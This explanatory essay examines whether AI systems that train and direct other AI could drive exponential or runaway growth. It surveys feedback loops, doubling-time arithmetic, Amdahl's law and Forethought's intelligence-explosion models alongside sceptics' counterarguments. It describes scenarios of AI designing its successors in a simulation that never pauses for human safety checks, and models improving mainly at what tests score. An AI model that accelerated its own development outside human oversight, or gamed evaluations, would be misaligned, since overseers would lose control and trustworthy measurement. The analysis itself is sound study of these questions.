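# Can AI agents that build, train and direct other AI produce exponential growth in output?

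## What would count as exponential growth in AI output

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve their successors. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of building AI. By 2026, AI models were writing text to train other models, writing much of the code that trains and runs them, and handing parts of long jobs to other AI models. Each of these activities can form a feedback loop, in which a process's output becomes an input to its next round. Savings that earn compound interest and a population of rabbits with plenty of grass both grow through such loops. Their growth is exponential, meaning it continues at a constant percentage rate, until something runs short. Whether AI output could grow this way depends partly on what counts as output.

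The idea goes back to a 1965 passage by the British statistician I. J. Good, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 on, and perhaps with coining it. They also dispute Good's "unquestionably", because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines that design better machines may still progress more and more slowly.

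### Three loops

In the data loop, developers train one model on text written by another. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company Pleias and several European universities, describes a full example. The researchers started with passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens. (A token, about a short word, is the unit used to count and price model output.) They used examples from a frontier model, one of the most capable available, to train two smaller models, one to write questions about a passage and the other to write reasoned answers. They ran both models over every passage and added some exercises in arithmetic, editing and creative writing. This produced almost 80 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times the length of the source text. They then trained a set of new models on this material alone.

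The code loop runs through software, and its worker is usually an agent, an AI model that acts in steps, using tools to do things such as run code or search the web. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. Karpathy gave an agent a 630-line program that trains a small language model. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments on the code and the model's settings and found 20 changes that shortened training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

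In the delegation loop, agents hand work to other agents. They can form an agent chain, in which one agent's output is the next one's input or instruction, or an agent swarm, in which many agents work on one problem in parallel. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company uses its own Claude models, its agents now "delegate hours of work to other agents". The essay also describes a swarm that worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. Progress was measured as the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using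 about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

None of these examples closes the loop. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent was tuning a different, much smaller model than the one that powered it. The Pleias models did not replace the frontier model that supplied the first examples. For growth to feed on itself, the improved model has to do the next round of work better than its predecessor did.

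### Five measures of output

"Output" can mean the tokens that models produce, the lines of code they write, the experiments they run, the capability of the resulting models, or the economic and scientific value of all this work. These are easy to confuse because all five tend to rise during rapid progress, but they can rise at different rates. Total value is volume multiplied by value per unit, so if the number of tokens doubles every year while useful results per million tokens halve, the number of useful results stays constant. Useful results can also grow faster than tokens when a better model gets the same result from less text.

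Token counts are a poor guide to capability. The Pleias team trained three otherwise identical models with the same amount of computing, one on its synthetic text and two on material from Wikipedia and web documents. The synthetic-text model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than the other two, even after they had received extra training in following instructions. Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, trained on at least 80 times as many tokens as the team's models, but they came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones.

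At Anthropic, the volume of code has grown more than staff think their output has. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day to the company's codebase as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median guess was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than that.

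The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress. Karpathy's agent needed 700 experiments to find 20 improvements, an average of 35 for each. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the same tool overnight on one of the company's models and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. The two gains are not really comparable, since the models and goals differed, and a program that nobody has tuned before has more room for improvement.

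Capability has no natural unit, so a claim that it is growing exponentially tells us very little unless it specifies the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study published by the research group Forethought, uses chess as an example. A program that gains 100 points a year on the Elo rating scale is improving linearly on that scale. But Elo is logarithmic. Each 100 points multiplies the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so those odds grow exponentially. Reliability also looks different depending on how it is measured. A system that used to fail once in 100 tasks and now fails once in 1,000 has raised its success rate only from 99% to 99.9%, but it goes ten times as long between failures.

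Economic value is the measure of output least directly tied to the feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better training algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed. This is most plausible if AI improves quickly at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and slowly at other work. Some value also takes time that no model can shorten. Anthropic concedes, for example, that more intelligence cannot reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until those decades have passed.

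### Growth and doubling times

The simplest way to tell kinds of growth apart is by how long each doubling takes. In every row of the table, output starts at 1 and takes two years to double for the first time.

| Type of growth | Years from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | Total years to reach 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
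| Faster than exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Fading (an S-curve with a ceiling at 10) | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | never | never |

Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The fading curve in the last row is hard to distinguish from an exponential early on. After two doublings it is only five months behind, a difference that any noise in the data would hide. It reaches the third doubling nearly three years late and never reaches a fourth.

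The faster-than-exponential row follows a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published in 1985. In it, AIs do all the research that makes computers faster. Each time computer speed doubles, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, when computer speed becomes infinite in the model. Some faster-than-exponential growth instead stays finite at every date, such as a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on.

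*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes the two cases by generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If each loop takes time T and multiplies output by m, the doubling time is T / log₂(m). A six-month loop that raises output by half gives a doubling time of about ten months. Developers can shorten the doubling time by gaining more per loop or by completing loops faster, but output can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. That looks very unlikely for AI. An agent can revise its own instructions in seconds, but designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades.

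If laps have a minimum length and each one multiplies output by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential. The paper sketches a history in which AI capability first grows exponentially at a human pace, then speeds up as AI takes over the research and laps get shorter, then grows exponentially again at a much higher rate, and finally levels off. In that case, the last three rows of the table could each describe the same technology at a different time.

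### A chain of work

Suppose each hour of work triggers k further hours in the next round. If k is 0.5, one hour of work leads to half an hour, then a quarter of an hour, and the total never passes two hours. For any k below one, the total approaches 1/(1−k) hours, which can still be large. It is ten hours when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. If k is one, each round adds one more hour, so the total grows linearly. If k is above one, the work in each round grows exponentially. When k is 1.1, it doubles about every seven rounds and is more than a hundred times its starting size after fifty.

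The mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann described a threshold of this sort in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes him on a "critical size" of complexity for machines that build machines. Below that size, each machine makes a simpler one and the process is "degenerative", while above it the process "can become explosive". Yudkowsky calls the corresponding outcome for AI an intelligence "fizzle" when k is below one, "combustion" when it is slightly above one, and "explosion" when it is far above one.

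Yudkowsky illustrates k with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. There k was the number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It was 1.0006, so a doubling took about 1,155 generations. A small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, which lengthened the average generation so much that the reaction doubled only every two minutes. This gave Fermi time to watch it and shut it down. If k had reached 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium, but the same arithmetic applies to both, in that k determines whether there is growth and the generation time determines how fast it is.

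Whether k measures growth in output depends on what it counts. If an agent splits a job into ten parts and gives each part to another agent, which does the same again, a thousand agents are at work after three rounds. k is ten, and token use may well grow very fast. But the job is no bigger, and the delegation stops once the parts are done. Delegation produces growth in useful work only if the finished work makes further useful work possible, for instance by yielding a better model or earning money to run more agents.

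### Amdahl's law

Even a loop that works well speeds up only some of the steps in building AI. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the effect on the whole. If a share p of a job's time goes to steps that become s times faster, and the other steps stay as they are, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days in which 80 go to writing code and 20 to deciding what to build and checking the result. Agents that write code ten times faster cut the 80 days to 8. The project now takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster, not ten. If coding took no time at all, the 20 other days would remain, and no improvement in coding could ever push the overall gain above five.

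After the tenfold speed-up, those 20 days make up 71% of the project, up from 20%. Anthropic has already seen this effect. As its staff produced more code, human review of the code became a new bottleneck. The law also means that a large speed-up in one task can have a much smaller effect on a whole project. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same small training program to speed up, and the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If that kind of work took up half of a research project (an invented figure), the speed-up for the whole project would have risen only from 1.5 times to just under 2.

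Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but people take on more when labor is cheap. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have made them. The formula leaves out this extra output, though fixes that had waited so long were probably not the company's bottleneck.

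A speed-up of any size also does not make growth exponential by itself. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped improving, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress along the same curve as before. For the pace to keep rising, agents must also take over more of the steps, which raises p. Research overall can become at most 5 times faster when agents can speed up 80% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

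## The case that the loops will compound

Amdahl's law limits what automation can do as long as people still do some of the work. The best-developed argument for runaway growth assumes they do none of it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would follow if AI could do every task in AI research, from posing the questions to testing the finished model. They also assume that the supply of chips stops growing at that point, which avoids sceptics' frequent objection that an intelligence explosion would have to wait for new chips. All further progress then has to come from software, by which Eth and Davidson mean everything except the hardware: training methods, data, model designs, and the tools and prompts around a model.

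### More researchers from the same chips

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the chips could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, Davidson guesses in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred people drive the biggest innovations in AI.

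But a copy might not match a top researcher. The first AI able to do the whole job may need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten this thinking time soon afterwards. They guess that the extra labor would make AI software double in efficiency every one or two months, instead of about every six.

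So far this is a single jump in speed. To show how one jump could lead to more, they use a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AIs. The easy discoveries come first, so suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

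If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and all of them fit into eight months. Solomonoff's model reached infinity in the same way, but every doubling in it took the same amount of work. Eth and Davidson show that growth can still be faster than exponential when research gets harder, if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. If each needs exactly twice as many, growth is exponential.

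They express this condition as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below. Their best guess with chips held fixed is 0.5 to 2, so growth could either accelerate or slow. Even slowing growth could be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve about thirtyfold within ten months.

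Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles. One is that researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and a million AI researchers would have to share them. They reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also help predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that past researchers may have made easy discoveries each time hardware reached a new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, there would be no new scales, and returns to research could fall much faster than the historical record implies.

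The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Overall, they call an explosion "at least decently likely" and add that nobody can be confident either way.

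### Simulating the acceleration

Davidson and Tom Houlden quantify the argument in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine an AI company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Research labor rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less, because parallel workers get in each other's way and share the same chips for experiments. In a simple formula that allows for both effects, 30 times as many workers raise the pace 2.8 times and 30 times the thinking speed raises it 5.5 times, or about 15 times together. Another team asked five AI researchers about the same scenario. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, which Davidson and Houlden convert to an average of about 10 for software. The paper's own estimate is a range of 2 to 32,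 with a median of 8.

After this first jump, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of parallel workers doubles. Its median is 0.3, so twice as many workers raise the pace by only 23%. The median for r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With both at their medians, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 75% in the toy model's explosion. That is barely faster than exponential growth.

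The simulation also includes a ceiling on how good software can get, and r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches it. To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, so AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They then list ways AI could beat the brain, such as more and better training data, learning rules that biology cannot implement, and direct sharing of thoughts between copies. Altogether they allow for between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains. They admit "a fair amount of guesswork" here, and that the largest efficiency gain on record for one level of performance is about a hundredfold. At the median values, r drops below one a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress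 slows from then on.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges, and measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, to the first ChatGPT. The table compares their results with a simpler calculation in which software progress stays at the pace of the first jump.

| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the pace stays constant after the first jump |
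|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

The last column follows from the range of 2 to 32 alone. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. With chips fixed, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year. Their range gives a 60% chance that the first jump is at least that large.

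Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because runs that speed up and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The headline figure of about 60% depends mostly on how much faster a fully automated company would be on its first day. The loop matters more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible.

Allowing for retraining barely changes the results. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI taking over research gradually, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, probably because Davidson and Houlden gave that version a higher r and more room for improvement. In every version, the company never pauses for people to understand what is happening or to check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the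 specific numbers". They do believe that AI progress averaged over a year could easily become 3 times faster and might become 10 times faster, but will not become 30 times faster without a new kind of AI.

### Acceleration without research judgment

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI research can accelerate before it is fully automated. They expect "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because each researcher can direct far more work than before. To the objection that people still choose the problems, and that this is the most important part of research, they reply that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks,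 fix it and try again, and they say Claude is already good at that kind of work.

The premise is plausible, but it supports a large speed-up better than a compounding one. Favaro and Clark put direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5% and AI does the rest, researchers could spend all their time setting direction, and so direct 20 times as much work. A larger speed-up would require each decision to guide more work, or AI to make some of the decisions.

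Anthropic has some evidence that AI is learning to make research decisions. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models have improved at catching mistakes, but the test gives little reason to think that they choose better than a good researcher who is working well.

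Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because AI capabilities level off or because chips and electricity run short, while today's AI keeps spreading through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI designs its own successors, at a pace set by the supply of computing power and by how quickly the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. They think the world is probably heading for the second. They consider a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities they measure has begun to level off. That is fairly weak evidence, since growth that follows an S-curve doesn't level off early on either.

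### The example of mathematics

If AI research is mostly trial and error, progress in other trial-and-error fields may show what is coming. This reasoning changed the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the fall of 2026. He had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

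Patel's main example is how quickly AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the fall of 2026 an AI solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want proofs partly for the understanding they bring, whereas AI companies are happy with any change that makes a model better, even if no one knows why it works.

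Patel's critics reply that AI progress is much harder to measure than the correctness of a proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel proposes several measures that would be hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He expects an AI that excels at AI research but is unremarkable elsewhere to produce as much general progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so his forecast falls between the 3-year and 10-year results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

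Ideas are also harder to test in AI research than in mathematics. An AI working on a proof can make thousands of attempts for the price of the tokens, and a proof checker can judge them with little compute. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. AI's work in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it can generate and combine ideas quickly, but weaker evidence of how fast it can test ideas that need an experiment.

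Forecasters still disagree about the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), another of Patel's podcasts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at around 20%.

### Weaker loops already at work

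Some loops already run with people involved. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that "weak" forms of recursive improvement are probably under way. Its examples include software that searches for better model designs, AI that helps lay out computer chips, and AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models write and refine algorithms. It distinguishes improvement through code and designs, through data, and through division of labor. These correspond closely to the code, data and delegation loops.

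Their clearest example of a loop that closed is an AI generating its own training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its search through possible moves found better ones than its neural network would have picked alone. Training on those moves improved the network, which then guided a better search. AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play with no change to its design. However, the rules of each game determined who had won, and few real tasks can be judged so reliably. Genewein and colleagues name the lack of fast, trustworthy evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

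Genewein and colleagues have less evidence for delegation. Division of labor could compound if specialized agents saved resources and the group used the savings to add more specialists, as human societies have done. But most of today's agent groups are copies of one general model with different instructions, and they gain mainly from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues write that self-improvement may fizzle out relatively quickly, and that researchers need "recursive improvement scaling laws" to forecast from early data where self-improvement will level off.

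### Which steps have evidence behind them

Eth and Davidson's argument is a chain, and some of its links are much better supported than others.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The chips that train a model can run very many copies of it | Observed | AI adds little labor |
| AI takes over every research task | Extrapolated from AI's growing share of the work | Amdahl's law caps the speed-up |
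| Many copies do the work of many good researchers | Observed on a few well-defined problems, otherwise extrapolated | The first jump is small |
| On fixed chips, each doubling of software needs less than twice the research of the last | Extrapolated from years in which computing power grew quickly | Progress speeds up once, then fades |
| Software is still far from its ceiling | Mostly guesswork | Acceleration ends early |

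The difference between self-sustaining acceleration and a large one-time speed-up is whether each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. No measurement so far tests this directly. In November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but a one-time doubling of speed would produce the same result.

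Davidson himself told Transformer that limited computing power was "the strongest objection" to a software intelligence explosion. Much depends on how far AI researchers can rely on small experiments, and the early examples are mixed. The changes that Karpathy's agent found carried over to a larger model, but the results of Anthropic's swarm did not carry over cleanly. Eth and Davidson also suggest checking whether past advances such as the transformer depended on the rapid growth in computing power at the time. If most did, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips than the historical data imply.

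## The case that growth will fade or stay limited

Most sceptics of an intelligence explosion accept that AI is speeding up AI research, but doubt that the speed-up will feed on itself for long. Their simplest argument is that every feedback loop eventually reaches a limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older essay, gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until the market filled up around 2015. AI will reach some limit too, but this tells us little about the next ten years, because a loop that levels off after a millionfold improvement would still look like an explosion. Sceptics make a more useful argument when they name something that would stop the loop early.

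### Friction inside the loop

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks AI companies will get "lossy" self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) lists three requirements for recursive self-improvement. Models must be able to keep producing their successors, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, because the more chips and agents a company puts on a problem, the more their work overlaps. He expects progress to seem "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

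One source of friction is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve. Karpathy's agent worked to reduce a model's error in predicting text it had not seen, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. The difficulty grows in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge there is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers are good at getting many ideas to work together, a skill that most tests of AI research don't measure.

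Another friction is coordination. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to hit the same problem soon enough, partly because copies of one model tend to come up with similar solutions. He also points out that people will keep deciding who gets the chips. Agents may be free to run optimizations that need little computing, but a company is unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth of it for experiments that no person oversees. He considers this last friction fairly small.

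*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes a similar limit by comparing an agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. The harvest jumps at first, but returns then fall sharply because the remaining apples are out of reach. Someone has to build a taller robot to pick more.

Lambert doubts that today's methods lead there. He writes that AI is automating engineering and will take over routine model research next, but that neither gives it an obvious route to discoveries that open up new approaches. According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, made a similar point on Patel's podcast. O'Neill argued that AI's progress looks smooth from a distance but rests on many separate inventions, and that today's AI may not be capable of the next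 one. His example is the decision to train models to predict the next token of ordinary text, at a time when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. He thinks the decision came from human intuition and that no process of optimization would have led to it.

The best reply is that these frictions affect the agents of 2026 and later agents may not face them. The shortage of good tasks, for example, will ease if models learn to choose tasks well. Lambert has also underestimated AI before. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he predicted that even in a few years AI would not cause "seismic shifts in the nature of certain domains". About a year and a half later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and mathematics now looks like a partial counterexample. It is only partial because proofs are unusually easy to check, while Lambert's doubts concern research with many goals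 at once.

Lambert's forecast is also hard to test, because he does not say on what scale progress would be linear. The effects could still be large, since he thinks AI could become good enough to replace most remote workers.

### Diminishing returns at every step

Amdahl's law stops applying once people do none of the work, but the objection of Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, would still hold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argues that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, by a factor of roughly five to ten. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that every step of the loop has diminishing returns that come from the difficulty of the problems, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove them. He adds that running many more copies does not remove them either, because extra agents mostly add speed and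 do less to solve harder problems.

His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments. Diminishing returns compound when the output of one step is the input to the next. If doubling the number of experiments produced 50% more progress (an invented figure), doubling the tokens would produce only about 4% more.

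Naam also reports that, by Anthropic's account, more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If so, using AI to build better AI may only be keeping progress steady, not speeding it up. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive, but the next improvement takes four times as much work as the last. New models would then arrive no faster than before, even though AI had transformed the researchers' jobs.

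Returns could in principle fall so steeply that even fully automated research would hardly accelerate. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives an example. If a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows like T log(T), barely faster than linear. Going from a thousand units of intelligence to a million would only double the rate of improvement. The post calls it "very plausible" that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does, but offers no measurement.

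Eth and Davidson of Forethought also assume that research gets harder. They disagree with Naam about how steeply returns diminish, and the OpenAI figures don't show who is right. Experiments need chips as well as tokens, so a chip shortage could have limited their number. The agents may also have made each experiment better, which wouldn't show up in the number of experiments.

Naam also saw no signs of runaway acceleration in September, but in November METR published an estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, on the grounds that competitors might copy its techniques. Many people reconsidered their forecasts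 after reading the report, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The doubling makes it harder to argue that AI is merely offsetting the growing difficulty of research, although it is not runaway acceleration.

Naam admits that he could be wrong, writing that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and "I could well be next". That record is a good reason to distrust any forecast that AI is about to slow down. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because forecasters would also have underestimated progress if they had failed to extrapolate a fast but constant rate of improvement.

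### Getting better only at what can be scored

Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but predicts in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI improving itself inside a data center would appear to approach superintelligence while learning mainly to do well on tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed observes that models become good at what they can practise. Much of their recent progress comes from training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that builds them, says each one takes an engineer a week and is meant to fix a single weakness in a frontier model. Coding is unusually easy to practise because the internet is full of actual code, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on those to training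 AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed argues that even if future models learn more from less data, this won't help where there is no relevant data. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks most jobs are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

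Reed doubts that AI researchers who simulated the missing practice could tell whether the simulation was working. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Checking would be harder still for a task like winning an election. Reed also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets reveal information nobody has in advance. Data on customers' preferences does not exist until they choose between products, so even a perfect simulator could not supply it. AI would therefore have to learn most jobs by doing them, at the speed of ordinary business.

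Patel used to hold a related view. Introducing a debate with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he wrote that he had expected data from human experts to be a major bottleneck. He has since countered, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that methods invented for one task tend to work on others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many fields.

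In a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, Patel also compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and producing synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else. This is good evidence against the claim that every field needs its own experts to prepare the data. But filtering cannot recover what nobody wrote down, so Reed's main point still holds.

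Another reply is that AI does not need to know a job in advance if it can learn quickly once it starts. Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel that today's models need so much data only because of limitations that will "melt away relatively quickly" when research accelerates. Reed objects that researchers cannot tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems. Unfamiliar video games might provide some of that range, but nobody knows how well skill at learning games would transfer to learning a profession.

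Companies have started to retrain models sooner on data from their use. O'Neill's example, Zhang Yaqi reports, is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor tests a new version internally and releases it if it has improved. But O'Neill warns that after hundreds of small updates of the usual kind, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, changes the model less and so preserves more of these abilities, but it also adds little new knowledge.

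Reed's argument is stronger against sudden superintelligence in every field than against the research loop. AI research is mostly coding and has many measures of success, so the loop could speed up while models remained poor at running a company.

### People and institutions

The political scientists and computer scientists who stress slow adoption make a different claim, about the effects of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast society changes will depend more on people and organizations. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

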